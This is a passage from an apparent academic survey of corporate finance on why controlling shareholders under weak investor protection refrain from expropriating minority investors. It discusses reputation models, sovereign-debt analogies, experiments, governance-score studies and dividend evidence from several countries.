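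Controllers can often get around these conditions because outsiders often cannot tell tunneling from a fair deal or a bad year. Investors who punish every fall in profits will punish honest controllers too, but if they excuse every fall that has a plausible explanation, a controller can take money whenever it has one.

Investors may also learn little from past conduct about what a controller plans to do. Kang notes that a roving controller usually attracts investors and waits a while before looting, so at first it can look just like a stationary one. Investors can more easily see whether a family owns the company and employs its children as managers. Kang suggests treating this as an imperfect sign of a long horizon.

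Investors in countries with weak courts may also have few other places to put their money. Their governments often restrict investment abroad, few local funds invest there, and people tend to prefer companies they know. Kang uses these limits to explain why people keep buying shares in companies whose controllers steal from them. But the same limits weaken investors' threat to withhold money. Some threat remains because investors can still choose another local company.

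Selling shares is a weak way for minority investors to punish a controller, because no money leaves the company when one investor sells to another. The price may fall, so the company will raise less the next time it issues shares, but this does not matter to a controller that never plans to issue any. Kang concludes that the departure of minority investors threatens only stationary controllers.

Gilson proposes that even controllers who don't need more equity may hold back, because they need other companies to trade with them. In countries where courts do not enforce commercial contracts, companies have to trade with partners they trust. If customers and suppliers heard that a controller had cheated its shareholders, they might expect it to cheat them too. A company might even keep minority investors as "a kind of hostage" to show its trading partners that it can be trusted. Gilson presents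 this as a hypothesis and does not test it. It also depends on trading partners caring how a company treats its shareholders, and a supplier that always gets paid on time may not care.

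## Does restraint collapse if the need for capital will one day end?

A mine runs out of ore, and a successful company may eventually earn more than it can usefully invest. In both cases the controller may know roughly when it will raise money from outsiders for the last time. If investors know this too, they may stop supplying money long before that date.

Suppose everyone knows that a company will sell new shares in years 1, 2 and 3 and never again. Its controller cares only about money and can take everything that investors put in. After the year 3 sale, the controller has no later sale to protect, so it takes the money. Investors foresee this and buy nothing in year 3. The controller then has no reason to behave well after the year 2 sale, because good behavior would not bring in any money in year 3. Investors foresee that too and buy nothing in year 2, and the same reasoning rules out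 the sale in year 1. The company raises nothing, whether it plans three sales or thirty, although both sides would have gained from honest sales.

If the controller could take only half of the money, investors would still buy shares in year 3, at half price. But they would pay that price regardless of how the controller had behaved in earlier years, so the controller would still have had no reason to hold back. Unraveling therefore removes the controller's restraint in both cases, but it stops investment only if the controller can take so much that investors would not buy shares at any price.

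The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* discusses this problem as the chainstore paradox, after a similar argument about a chain of shops that fights a competitor in one town to frighten off others elsewhere. An uncertain end date breaks the argument, because there is always some chance of another sale. But if everyone knows that the company will need no more money after 40 years at the latest, the argument holds again, because the reasoning can start from that date. The chapter treats even an infinite horizon as an unsatisfactory solution, because without a last period restraint is possible, but so are many other outcomes, including constant looting.

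Shleifer and Vishny point out that the problem is broader, because a manager will default whenever future access to capital is worth less than the cost of paying investors. If such circumstances are possible but not certain, investors can charge for the risk. With a 10% chance of losing everything, they need about 11% more in the other cases to break even. But the higher payments make default attractive in more circumstances, and in bad cases nobody invests.

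### A debtor that can save

Shleifer and Vishny credit this backward reasoning to Bulow and Rogoff's *Sovereign Debt* (1989), but that paper's best-known result rests on a different argument, which does not need a last period. Bulow and Rogoff conclude that, under fairly general conditions, a reputation for repayment cannot support lending to small countries, so lenders need direct sanctions, such as the power to disrupt a defaulter's trade.

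Suppose a country's income alternates between 120 in good years and 80 in bad ones. It borrows 20 in every bad year and repays 22 in the next good year, so it can spend 100 in bad years and 98 in good ones. Now suppose it defaults in a good year and deposits 18.2 abroad, also at 10% interest. It can withdraw 20 in the following bad year and spend 100, as before. In good years it can now spend 101.8, because it deposits 18.2 instead of repaying 22. The country is better off in every good year from then on, even if nobody ever lends to it again.

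Real harvests do not alternate so neatly, and a run of bad years could use up the deposit. Bulow and Rogoff therefore let the country buy foreign insurance that pays out after a bad harvest. The country pays in advance, so the insurer does not have to trust it. Eaton and Gersovitz had already recognised that a country with its own reserves has less to lose by defaulting. In Bulow and Rogoff's model it has nothing to lose, even though it will face bad harvests forever, because it can use the money it keeps by defaulting to get through them without loans.

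This argument works only if somebody will reliably return the country's savings. In *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter*, Kletzer and Wright study a world in which nobody, including the institutions that might hold those savings, can be forced to keep a promise. They find that lending can still survive, because all parties expect to gain from continuing the relationship.

Their reply may not help minority investors much. A controller in a country with weak courts can often deposit money in a country with strong ones, so its own savings are safe even though its investors' money is not. It can also invest what it takes in a business it owns outright.

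The behavior of governments only partly supports Bulow and Rogoff. In their survey *Sovereign Debt*, Aguiar and Amador (2013) report that governments of fast-growing countries tend to pay down debt and accumulate assets abroad, so at least some countries can save instead of borrowing. But they also cite research on 90 defaults in which the median country owed 5% more relative to its national income after renegotiating with its creditors than when it defaulted, so these countries did not use default to escape from debt. Governments in trouble may be too impatient to save, in which case they still need lenders.

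### Imitating an honest controller

The models so far assume that investors know the controller will steal from them whenever doing so is profitable. *Going Public with Asymmetric Information, Agency Costs and Dynamic Trading* (Gomes 1997) drops this assumption, as does the version published in 2000, *Going Public without Governance*. Investors in these models do not know whether a controller is honest, so a dishonest one can gain by imitating an honest one while it still has shares to sell.

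In a simple example, a company earns 100 in each of two years and then closes, and its controller owns 80% of it. An honest controller takes only its share of the profits, while a dishonest one can divert half the earnings. Investors think the controller is equally likely to be honest or dishonest, and they will see whether it diverts money in the first year.

A dishonest controller will divert 50 in the second year, because it has no later sale to protect. If investors still think after the first year that the controller is as likely to be honest as dishonest, they will value the whole company's second-year earnings at 75, halfway between 100 and 50. If they saw the controller divert money in the first year, they will value those earnings at 50.

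By diverting 50 in the first year, the controller gains 50 but loses 40 as an 80% shareholder, for a net gain of 10. It also reduces the price of the whole company by 25. Restraint therefore pays only if it plans to sell more than 40% of the company between the two years. If it sells 50%, its income is as follows:

| | Diverts in year one | Holds back in year one |
|---|---|---|
| Year-one income | 90 | 80 |
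| Proceeds from selling 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| Year-two income | 65 | 65 |
| Total | 180 | 182.5 |

The controller diverts money in the second year in both cases. The investors who paid 37.5 for half the company then receive 25. An honest controller would have paid them 50, so they break even on average.

The 40% threshold assumes that investors expect every dishonest controller to hold back in the first year, so they learn nothing from restraint. If they expected every dishonest controller to divert, restraint would convince them that a controller was honest, and the price would rise to 100. A dishonest controller who planned to sell more than 20% would then gain from holding back. For planned sales between 20% and 40%, some dishonest controllers hold back and others divert. With a planned sale of 30%, for example, half of them hold back, and the price after a clean first year is 83.3, at which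 a dishonest controller gains equally from diverting and holding back.

In this example, the prospect of a later sale also benefits people who buy shares at the start. Investors would value the company's total earnings at 150 if dishonest controllers diverted money in both years, and at 175, about 17% more, if all of them held back in the first year. If investors knew the controller was honest, they would value the earnings at 200, so restraint in the first year recovers half of the loss. Gomes concludes that reputation can make going public much less costly and may help sustain emerging stock markets that protect minority shareholders poorly.

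### What the result depends on

A controller may lose control if it sells enough shares to make restraint worthwhile. To keep half the shares in the example, it can sell only 30%, which is too little to restrain every dishonest controller. Gomes finds that reputation works better when managers can sell more without losing control, and that allowing them to issue non-voting shares can therefore make the stock market more efficient. These shares let a controller keep power with a small stake, but in this model they also give it a reason to behave well until it has sold them.

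Restraint also depends on the controller starting with a large stake. If it owned 60% of the company instead of 80%, diverting 50 would bring it a net gain of 20. To lose as much through a lower share price, it would have to sell 80% of the company, which is more than it owns.

Restraint also requires that investors can detect diversion and that there are enough honest controllers to imitate. If investors had only a 50% chance of noticing diversion, restraint would pay only if the controller planned to sell its entire 80% stake. If fewer than a quarter of controllers were honest, the price after a clean first year would be so close to 50 that no sale could make all the dishonest ones hold back. Some would still hold back, and more years would make imitation more attractive. But if investors were certain that a controller was dishonest, it would have no reputation to protect, and restraint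 would unravel again.

Honest controllers must also want to sell, or selling would itself be a sign of dishonesty. But they would be selling shares in earnings of 100 at a price based on 75. They might accept this if most of their wealth was in one company and they wanted to spread their risk. Honest controllers who cared less about risk would keep their shares, so a larger proportion of sellers would be dishonest and the price would fall further.

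### Growth may not be enough

In the 2000 version, Gomes finds that a growing company's need for money does not create a reputation for treating shareholders well if banks or riskless debt can fund the growth.

Suppose the company in the example needs 60 for a new factory and owns land that is certain to cover a loan of that size. A bank can lend the 60 at the same interest rate whether or not the controller is honest. If the controller has no plans to sell shares, a low share price costs it nothing, so it can divert 50 from the company, gain 10 and still build the factory.

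However, borrowing does not help a controller that wants to reduce its risk. It must repay a riskless loan even if the business does badly, so it still bears the risk. It can pass part of the risk to other people by selling them shares, but they will pay less if they expect it to steal from them. In Gomes's model, the controller therefore refrains from stealing because it wants to sell shares and spread its risk. A controller that has already spread its wealth widely, or that doesn't mind risk, has no such reason to hold back, however fast its company is growing.

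The result depends heavily on the debt being safe. A lender needs property that it can seize, and courts that are too weak to protect shareholders may not protect lenders either. If lenders fear that the controller will cheat them, they will care about the controller's record, as they do in Diamond's model. Growth could then discourage the controller from cheating them. It would protect shareholders only if lenders took theft from shareholders as a warning about their own loans.

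### Do people really imitate honesty?

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, tested this kind of imitation with an eight-round lending game. In each round a lender could lend or refuse, and a borrower who got a loan could repay it or keep the money. The experimenters set the payoffs so that most borrowers earned more in a round by keeping the money, but a few earned more by repaying. Lenders could not tell the two types apart. The theory predicts that the first type will repay at first to look like the second, then default more and more often as the end approaches.

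After some practice, people behaved roughly like this, except that borrowers repaid more often and for longer than predicted. Camerer and Weigelt could explain the difference by assuming that lenders saw an additional 17% chance that a borrower preferred to repay. Other researchers later got similar results with the same payoffs, but when they changed the borrowers' payoffs, behavior did not move in the direction the theory predicted. People do seem to protect a reputation when they know the game will end, but the theory may be wrong about why.

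*The Threat of Exclusion and Implicit Contracting* (Brown and Serra-Garcia, 2016) tests a situation closer to the one Bulow and Rogoff describe. The experiment paired 186 students as lenders and borrowers for seven periods. The lender could lend up to 10 units per period, the borrower's investment tripled in value, and the borrower could refuse to repay. If everyone were selfish and knew that everyone else was, unraveling would prevent any lending.

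In one version, a borrower who defaulted had to cash in the investment and needed a new loan to invest again. In 48% of the pairs, the lender lent and the borrower repaid for at least the first five periods. Borrowers defaulted more often in the last period, and more lenders refused to lend. In the other version, a defaulter could keep the loan and reinvest it until the end, and only 12% of pairs kept lending and repaying for the first five periods.

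The payoffs explain why borrowers were more tempted to default in that second version. Suppose a borrower receives a loan of 10 each period, turns it into 30, and repays 20, keeping 10 as profit. Repaying six times and defaulting in the last period earns the borrower 90. Defaulting immediately earns 30 if the borrower has to cash in the investment, but 150 if the borrower can keep reinvesting the loan.

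When defaulters could keep the money, lenders made smaller loans and earned 10.74 units per period, compared with 13.04 in the other version and 10 for not lending at all. Fewer lending relationships broke down early when lenders competed, partly because competition lowered interest rates, which made default less tempting.

These results suggest that a known end date damages restraint less than the controller's ability to keep and invest what it takes. However, the students' honesty probably helped. In a separate game played only once, fewer than 15% of the borrowers behaved as if they cared only about money. In Brown and Serra-Garcia's theory, a much smaller share of honest borrowers can be enough to lead some selfish borrowers to imitate them. If honest borrowers will repay up to twice the loan, one in 128 is enough over seven periods. Students playing for about 20 euros or 30 dollars may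 also be more honest than people who control large companies.

### When Chinese controllers gained the right to sell

A Chinese reform offers a rough test of Gomes's idea outside the laboratory. Many controlling shareholders of listed Chinese companies, including the state, held shares they could not trade on the stock exchange. In April 2005 the government began converting these into tradable shares, which allowed controllers to sell at market prices. If controllers refrain from expropriating minority investors because they want a good price for their own shares, the reform should have made them treat those investors better.

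*Principal–principal agency problems and stock price crash risk* found that share price crashes became less likely after the reform. The decline was greater in companies whose controllers owned more shares, and in those with more tunneling beforehand. *Split Share Structure Reform, Corporate Governance, and the Foreign Share Discount Puzzle* reports that foreign investors' discount on Chinese companies also shrank, especially where the state owned more of the company or more of the shares had been restricted.

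Both findings fit Gomes's model, but neither directly measures how much controllers took. Researchers who looked more closely at controllers' dealings with their companies found mixed results. The reform also tied controllers' wealth more directly to the share price, which could have given them a reason to improve the company even if they had no reputation to protect.

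## Do firms that need outside money treat investors better?

If controllers hold back because they want more outside capital, the companies that need it most should treat their investors best. Durnev and Kim tested this in 27 countries in *To Steal or Not to Steal* (2004; final version in the *Journal of Finance*, 2005). They measured the treatment of investors with governance scores, which analysts and rating firms give companies based on how much they disclose and how well they protect shareholders.

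### Take the money or invest it?

Durnev and Kim's model resembles the one-period model of tunneling, except that taking money costs the controller the same fraction c of each unit, however much it takes in total. The fraction c is higher where the law is stronger. The controller gains 1 − α − c by taking a unit that would otherwise lie idle in the company, so it takes money only if c is below 1 − α.

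Suppose the controller has a 40% stake and c is 0.3. It keeps 0.7 of every unit it takes. A unit that the company invests at a return of R gives the controller 0.4R, so it will invest only in projects that return at least 1.75, a profit of 75%, and take the money that would have gone into less profitable ones. With a 50% stake, it would accept any project with a profit of at least 40%. With a 70% stake, c is no longer below 1 − α, so it would take nothing and fund every profitable project.

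Good investment opportunities restrain the controller because more projects clear this threshold. Suppose the company's best project returns 2 per unit, further projects return steadily less, and the company has just enough money for all the profitable ones. The controller with a 40% stake then takes 75% of the money. If the best project returned 3, it would take 37.5%. (The amount it takes is the same in both cases, because the model gives companies with better projects more money.)

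If c is 0.5, the same controller would take 25% with the poorer opportunities and 12.5% with the better ones. Better opportunities halve the share the controller takes under both legal systems, but they save investors three times as much where the law is weak. This is why Durnev and Kim expect a company's own circumstances to matter more in countries with weak law.

Needing more outside capital can leave a controller with less to take. Suppose a company has no money and a project that needs 60 and will be worth 200. The controller can sell at most half of the shares without losing control, so it raises 100, invests 60 and takes 40. If the project needed 100 and would be worth 250, the controller could raise 125 and take only 25. This calculation assumes that the controller will invest what the project needs. Theories of repeated borrowing and reputation are attempts to explain why the controller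 wouldn't take that money too.

### Scores for 859 companies

The governance scores came from two sources. The brokerage CLSA had its analysts answer 57 yes-or-no questions about each of 494 companies in 24 mostly emerging markets. The rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) checked which of 91 items of information each of 573 companies disclosed. The two lists shared 208 companies, so together they covered 859. Scores varied widely within countries. CLSA's overall scores for Indian companies, for example, ran from 29 to 83 out of 100.

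Durnev and Kim measured investment opportunities by sales growth from 1998 to 2000. They measured the need for outside capital as the actual growth of a company's assets minus the growth it could have achieved using only its profits and a proportional increase in debt. A company that earns 10% on its shareholders' money can grow by about 11% a year this way, so if its assets grew by 20%, it needed outside capital for the other 9 points. Because the measure allows for some borrowing, it partly answers Gomes's objection that a growing company can borrow instead of selling shares.

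For the strength of the law, they multiplied a country's score for shareholder rights by its score for the rule of law. The results ranged from 3.33 in Mexico to 41.65 in Hong Kong and Chile. After allowing for company size, industry, exports and other characteristics, they estimated these coefficients (an asterisk marks statistical significance at the 10% level):

| | CLSA overall score | CLSA investor-protection score | S&P disclosure score |
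|---|---|---|---|
| Sales growth | 14.09* | 21.27* | 35.74* |
| Need for outside capital | 4.36* | 16.22* | 9.15 |
| Strength of law | 0.49* | 1.01* | 0.35* |
| Sales growth × strength of law | −0.525* | −0.579* | −1.125* |
| Need × strength of law | −0.083 | −0.443* | −0.302 |

The negative numbers in the last two rows mean that growth and the need for capital matter less where the law is stronger. If a company's need for outside capital is 10 percentage points greater, these estimates put its investor-protection score 1.5 points higher in Mexico, 0.6 points higher in a country with average law, and 0.2 points lower in Hong Kong. If its sales growth is 10 percentage points higher, they put its overall score 1.2 points higher in Mexico and 0.8 points lower in Hong Kong. Under the model, growth should stop mattering once the law is strong enough to stop all taking, so the model does not predict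 this reversal. The reversal may only reflect the assumption that the effect changes in a straight line as the law gets stronger.

These effects are small on a 100-point scale. Durnev and Kim report a larger one, a gain of 4.86 points in the overall score when sales growth rises by one standard deviation. But they appear to have used the coefficient of 14.09 by itself, which applies only to a country with no legal protection. At an average level of protection, the same increase in growth would add less than one point.

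Figures for the controller's cash-flow stake cover only 173 of the companies that CLSA scored. Among these, companies whose controllers held larger stakes had higher investor-protection scores, up to a point. The estimated peak is at a stake of about 50% in Indonesia, where the law is weak, and about 15% in Hong Kong. Scores were also 8.6 points lower if the largest shareholder's share of the votes exceeded its share of the profits by at least 10 percentage points.

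### Do investors pay for good treatment?

Companies with higher scores were also worth more. A rise of one standard deviation in the overall score went with an increase of 0.17 in Tobin's q, or 9% of the average. The estimated gain was 13.2% in Mexico and 4.6% in Hong Kong. Durnev and Kim suggest that investors pay more for good treatment where it is rare. However, both estimates come from a single equation for 344 companies, and CLSA had scored only eight Mexican companies. The difference between strong and weak legal systems was barely significant at the 10% level.

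Klapper and Love (2002), in *Corporate Governance, Investor Protection, and Performance in Emerging Markets*, found a similar pattern in CLSA's scores for 374 companies in 14 countries. Companies with higher scores had a higher q and earned more on their assets. The relationship was twice as strong when they compared companies only within the same country, so it did not arise merely because some countries had both better companies and higher share prices.

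They also found that scores mattered more in countries where shareholder rights and courts were weak. They had tested whether good policies would be worth less there, because nobody could make a company keep its promises. But companies in those countries had lower scores on average, so good policies made up for only part of what the law failed to provide.

### Does the company matter less than its country?

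Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz (2004), in *Why Do Countries Matter so Much for Corporate Governance?*, give a reason why companies in poor countries might not improve their governance. Good auditors and independent directors cost money, and much of this cost is the same however much capital a company raises. If they cost 1 million a year and save the company 2% a year on the money it raises, they are worth having only if it raises more than 50 million, which may be impossible in a country with a small capital market. On this theory, a company's need for capital should do less to improve its treatment of investors in poor countries, even though investors there need protection most.

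Doidge and colleagues compared how much of the variation in scores a company's country alone could explain with how much its own characteristics (growth, need for capital, ownership, size and cash) could. They used a later version of the S&P scores and added a third set, from FTSE and the shareholder adviser ISS, for companies in rich countries.

| Scores | Company characteristics | Country | Both |
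|---|---|---|---|
| CLSA | 4% | 39% | 41% |
| S&P | 22% | 73% | 75% |
| FTSE and ISS | 6% | 72% | 73% |

In the poorer half of the countries that S&P covered, company characteristics explained only 2% of the variation, compared with 16% in the richer half. *Differences in Governance Practices Between US and Foreign Firms*, by Aggarwal, Erel and colleagues, also found that the country mattered. Only 12.7% of foreign companies adopted more governance measures than similar American ones, and being from a common-law country was the best predictor of doing so.

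A country can explain most of the variation because its rules apply to every company in it. The lowest S&P score in Finland was 71, while the lowest in South Korea was 5. Doidge and colleagues tried to remove the effect of such rules by measuring how far each company scored above the lowest in its country, and got similar results. Even so, a need for capital could affect companies' conduct and still explain little of the worldwide variation. Company characteristics that nobody measured could also explain much of the variation in CLSA scores, since country and known characteristics together explain only 41% of it.

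The results for sales growth are a more serious problem for Durnev and Kim. In the CLSA data, Doidge and colleagues at first found that faster-growing companies had higher scores. When they compared companies only with others in the same country, the coefficient fell from 5.4 to 1.9 and was no longer statistically significant, so part of the original relationship came from differences between countries.

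Durnev and Kim allowed for country differences using random effects, which assumes that unmeasured differences between countries are unrelated to the companies' characteristics. Doidge and colleagues tested and rejected this assumption in their own data. Their CLSA test did not exactly repeat Durnev and Kim's, because it did not let the effect of growth vary with the strength of the law, but it still makes the evidence on growth look fragile. The link between scores and company value is more robust, since Klapper and Love found that it became stronger when they compared companies within the same country.

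### What does a high score mean?

Durnev and Kim model how much a controller takes, but their data are mostly about company policies. *Corporate Governance and Performance around the World* (Love 2010) lists the questions behind CLSA's overall score. Some are about whether the company has a mission statement that gives priority to good governance, an English-language website and a board of no more than 12 people. Only a handful are about whether the people in charge have enriched themselves at shareholders' expense, and these concern known controversies, so a controller that hides its tunneling well could get full marks.

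The investor-protection score is closer to what the model describes, which is why Durnev and Kim report it separately. But a company scores lower on one of the seven questions if its majority shareholder group owns 40% or more, so some of the decline in scores at large stakes is automatic. Another question is whether senior managers are clearly trying to ensure that the share price reflects fair value. An analyst may be more willing to say yes when the price is high, and scores would then be correlated with company value even if good treatment of investors did not affect the price.

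The S&P scores avoid this problem because they only count disclosures. But they do not show what a company disclosed, and a company can publish full details of a deal that robs its shareholders. Durnev and Kim are somewhat reassured that the two sets of scores agree, but the correlation between them was only 0.20.

A firm with a low governance score can still treat its investors well. Doidge and colleagues point out that a controller with a large stake has less reason to steal, so it may see little point in paying for safeguards against theft. Love describes a study by Arcot and Bruno of British companies, which must either follow a governance code or explain why they don't. Companies that gave good reasons for departing from the code performed better than those that simply complied.

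### Companies without a score

CLSA chose large companies that already interested investors, and S&P's selection was similar. Durnev and Kim corrected for the effect of size with a standard two-step method. They used thousands of companies from the same countries to estimate how size affected a company's chance of getting a score, then adjusted their main results, which barely changed.

This does not correct for investor interest, which probably depends on how a company treats its shareholders. A fast-growing company may attract investors even if it treats them badly, while a slow-growing one may need a good record. The slow-growing companies with scores would then be unusually well behaved, and the estimates would understate the effect of growth. Companies that needed capital but had such bad reputations that no foreign investor followed them would also be missing, which would make the estimates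 overstate the effect.

Doidge and colleagues found that large companies, and those in industries that rely heavily on outside finance, were more likely to have a CLSA score. They tried correcting for this selection and reached similar conclusions. But they note that the worst countries have no companies in any of these samples, so the results may understate how much the country matters.

### Which came first?

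A company might grow because treating investors well brings in capital. A high share price could also attract foreign investors, who then press the company to improve. Klapper and Love had scores for only one date, so they could not tell whether good treatment came first.

Klapper and Love could address some other explanations. A company whose main assets are ideas may need stricter rules than one that owns machines, because ideas are easier to steal. It will also tend to have a high q, since accounts leave out much of the value of ideas. They controlled for this by including the ratio of fixed assets to sales, and the link between scores and company value remained.

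Durnev and Kim measured growth over the two years up to the date of the scores and company value over roughly the year after. They argue that their measure of the need for capital is a projection and therefore not a result of treating investors well. This is doubtful, because they calculate it from the actual growth of a company's assets. If investors distrusted a company and refused to finance it, its assets would grow more slowly and it would appear to need less capital.

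Durnev and Kim found no relationship between a company's growth or valuation and its score on CLSA's questions about social responsibility. There should have been one if analysts gave successful companies good marks for everything.

Durnev and Kim then jointly estimated how governance scores affect company value and how value affects scores. This requires instruments, so they assumed, for example, that a company's industry affects its value but not its governance, and that the riskiness of its shares affects its governance but not its value. Love calls these choices "quite arbitrary", and Durnev and Kim themselves advise caution. The estimated effect of the overall score on value roughly tripled. If reverse causation had inflated the first estimate, a good correction should have made it smaller. The increase may mean that noise in the scores had made the first estimate too low, or that the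 instruments are bad.

Changes in the law provide better evidence that protection affects share prices. Love describes Nenova's study of Brazil, where a law weakened minority investors' rights in 1997 and another restored some of them in 1999. The extra price that buyers paid for voting shares rose after the first law and returned to its old level after the second. But because the government changed the level of protection, this does not show that controllers choose to treat investors better when they need capital.

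Doidge and colleagues came closer to testing that. They measured a company's need for outside finance as the share of capital spending that American companies in the same industry could not fund from their own cash flow. A controlling owner in Thailand cannot change this figure by treating shareholders well, so good treatment cannot cause a high measured need.

In the richer countries, companies in industries that needed more outside finance had higher S&P disclosure scores. In the poorer countries, this was true only of companies listed on an American exchange. Among those, scores were 4.6 points higher when the need for outside finance was greater by an amount equal to all capital spending, compared with 0.02 points among companies without an American listing. This suggests that the need for capital improves conduct only if a company can reach investors with enough money to make the effort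 worthwhile. American disclosure rules alone would not explain the pattern, since they would raise scores in every industry. But only 57 companies from poorer countries had an American listing, and their controllers had chosen to list there, perhaps because they already planned to be more open.

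## Why do controllers pay dividends the law does not require?

Governance scores mostly measure a company's policies and disclosures. Dividends are easier to interpret because they are money that minority investors have received. The legal scholar Sáez Lacave points out that the law usually leaves the decision to pay them to the people who run the company. A controller that pays a dividend is therefore giving up cash it could have kept under its control.

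### How a dividend limits taking

In the first example of tunneling, a controller with a 30% cash-flow stake gained 28 by moving 40 out of its company. If the company pays out that 40 as a dividend instead, the controller receives 12 and minority investors receive the other 28, which the controller can no longer take. A controller with a smaller stake would give up more of the same dividend.

How much a dividend protects investors depends on what limited the controller's taking before the dividend. In the one-period model, a controller with a 20% stake took 30.4 in a good year, regardless of how much money the company had. If the company has 100 and pays a dividend of 50, the controller can still take 30.4 from the remaining 50. Only a dividend above 69.6 would force it to take less. But if the controller always takes 30% of what the company holds, a dividend of 50 cuts the amount taken from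 30 to 15.

Pyramids weaken the protection that dividends give minority investors. For example, a family might own 55% of a holding company that owns 55% of a manufacturer. If the manufacturer pays a dividend of 100, its outside shareholders get 45, which the family can no longer take. The other 55 goes to the holding company, where the family may still be able to tunnel it at the expense of that company's outside investors.

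### Two theories and a test

*Agency Problems and Dividend Policies Around the World* (La Porta et al., 2000) compares two explanations for dividends. In the outcome model, minority investors use their legal rights to extract cash from the controller, such as by electing their own directors or going to court when the controller oppresses them. In the substitute model, a controller that wants to sell shares later pays dividends to build a reputation for treating investors decently, which takes the place of legal protection.

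If minority investors use their legal rights to force companies to pay dividends, dividends should be higher where the law protects those investors better. Dividends should instead be higher where protection is weaker if controllers pay them to build a reputation for treating investors fairly, because controllers need that reputation less when the law is strong.

The theories also differ about fast-growing companies. Investors with strong rights can afford to let such a company keep its profits, since they expect to get their share later. Investors with weak rights will grab whatever they can, so on the first theory growth should make little difference to dividends in weak-law countries. On the second theory, fast-growing companies in those countries have the most reason to impress investors, because they will soon need more capital. They may therefore pay more than slow-growing ones. (This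 prediction is less firm, because they also have the best uses for the cash.)

La Porta and colleagues tested these predictions on the 1994 dividends of 4,103 companies in 33 countries. They excluded financial companies, state-owned companies, companies that made losses and five countries where the law required dividends. The typical common-law country had a median payout of 37% of earnings, compared with 25% in the typical civil-law country. They also divided countries by their score for shareholder rights, counting a score of 3 or less out of 6 as weak. In the 24 countries with enough companies to compare, the typical payouts were as follows:

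| | Fast-growing companies | Slow-growing companies |
|---|---|---|
| Weak shareholder rights | 31% | 21% |
| Strong shareholder rights | 29% | 40% |

Where rights were strong, fast-growing companies paid out significantly less than slow-growing ones, as the first theory predicts. Where rights were weak, fast-growing companies paid out more, which is consistent with the second theory, but the difference was not statistically significant. Across all 4,103 companies, after allowing for taxes on dividends, growth made almost no difference to payouts in weak-law countries. Among the slowest-growing tenth of companies, those in weak-law countries paid out 18 percentage points less of their earnings than those in strong-law countries. Among the fastest-growing tenth, they paid out about 4 points more, but not when dividends were measured against cash flow or sales. La Porta and colleagues concluded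 that the evidence favours the first theory.

However, their sample was not well suited to explaining restraint in countries with weak courts. Of the 910 companies in the weak-law group, 870 were from western Europe, while two were from South Korea, three from Taiwan and one from Indonesia. The median payout in Taiwan, Thailand and Mexico was between 46% and 69% of earnings, well above the common-law figure, but these medians are based on only 27 companies in total.

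Culture might also explain the differences between countries. Fidrmuc and Jacob (2008), in *A Cultural Explanation for the Agency Model of Dividends*, studied 6,982 companies in 41 countries and found that measures of national culture explained payouts better than legal origin did. Companies paid out more in individualistic countries and in those where people were less accepting of unequal power.

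### Who pays more under weak law?

A country's average payout is poor evidence of whether some of its controllers pay dividends for the sake of their reputation. Suppose every company in a strong-law country pays out 40% of its earnings. In a weak-law country, four-fifths of companies have no plans to sell shares and pay out 15%, while the remaining fifth pay out 45% to build a reputation that will attract investors. The weak-law country's average is only 21%, even though that fifth pay out a larger share of earnings than any company in the strong-law country.

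Gan, Lemmon and Wang make this argument in *Can Firms Build Capital-Market Reputation to Substitute for Poor Investor Protection?* They studied 17,483 companies in 40 countries from 1985 to 2005. Growing companies in countries with weak investor protection started paying dividends earlier than growing companies elsewhere, and paid more. Those that depended on selling shares also paid more than mature companies in the same countries. If investors were using the law to force companies to pay dividends, they would be unlikely to demand the most from companies that would soon need the money.

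Growing companies with a good dividend record also later raised more money by selling shares. Gan and colleagues found no such relationship in countries with strong legal protection for investors. Part of the relationship could be arithmetic, since a growing company that pays out 20 has to find another 20 somewhere. But that is true under any legal system, so it doesn't explain why the relationship is missing where the law is strong.

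Taiwan allows a comparison within one legal system. A typical listed company there has a single dominant owner, whom minority investors can do little to challenge. Kuo (2017), in *Reputation as a governance mechanism*, examined Taiwanese companies between 2000 and 2012. Kuo judged the risk of expropriation to be higher if the controller's share of votes far exceeded its share of profits, or if the controller or a relative was chief executive, whether or not that person also chaired the board. These higher-risk companies paid more dividends than others, were less likely to stop paying, and were more likely to resume. If investors had to force controllers to pay dividends, these companies should have paid less, because their controllers were harder to challenge.

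The pattern was stronger among young, small and growing companies, which have the most to gain from a good reputation. A family that only wanted income would have no obvious reason to take it from such companies. Investors also valued a dividend more highly when the risk of expropriation was greater. It is less clear why the controllers wanted a good reputation. In 2012 shares supplied less than 8% of Taiwanese companies' funds and debt about 40%, so Kuo relies on Gomes's argument that controllers want a good price when they sell some of their own shares.

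Investors may have to recognise the risk of expropriation before they can demand a dividend. In *Dividends and expropriation*, Faccio, Lang and Young (2001) compared companies in western Europe and East Asia, including many that belonged to business groups. They separated companies in which the group's controller held at least 20% of the votes from those in which it held 10% to 20%. In the first set, dividends were higher when the controller's share of the profits was small relative to its share of the votes. Such a controller gains little from a dividend and could gain much from tunneling, so Faccio and colleagues infer that investors saw the risk and insisted on dividends.

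When the controller held only 10% to 20% of the votes, companies tended to pay lower dividends if the controller's share of the profits was small. Investors seem to have been less alert when control was less obvious. Companies in this voting range made up about 15% of the Asian sample and 3% of the European one.

Group companies paid higher dividends in Europe than in Asia. The presence of several large shareholders was associated with higher dividends in Europe but lower ones in Asia. Faccio and colleagues suggest that in Europe large shareholders monitored the controller, while in Asia they helped it expropriate the other shareholders.

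The evidence from Brazil is weaker. In *Empresas do Governo e Multinacionais*, Fernandes (2019) compared 483 listed companies between 2003 and 2017 to see whether foreign and state owners bring a reputation with them or have to build one. Some of the private companies had joined the Novo Mercado, a section of the stock exchange with stricter protections for minority investors. In the table below, payout means dividends as a share of the previous year's operating profit, and investment means net purchases of fixed assets as a share of total assets.

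| Type of company | Median payout | Median investment |
|---|---|---|
| Private Brazilian, ordinary listing | 16.2% | 3.0% |
| Private Brazilian, Novo Mercado | 18.9% | 4.1% |
| Foreign-controlled | 24.2% | 5.2% |
| State owns 10% to 50% | 43.5% | 5.3% |
| State owns more than 50% | 18.0% | 3.0% |

Foreign-controlled and partly state-owned companies invested the most and paid the most in dividends, which Fernandes interprets as spending on reputation. But they were also more profitable. After allowing for profitability, size, debt and other characteristics, Fernandes found that neither group differed significantly from private companies with an ordinary listing. Only the majority-state companies stood out, as less inclined to pay than the rest.

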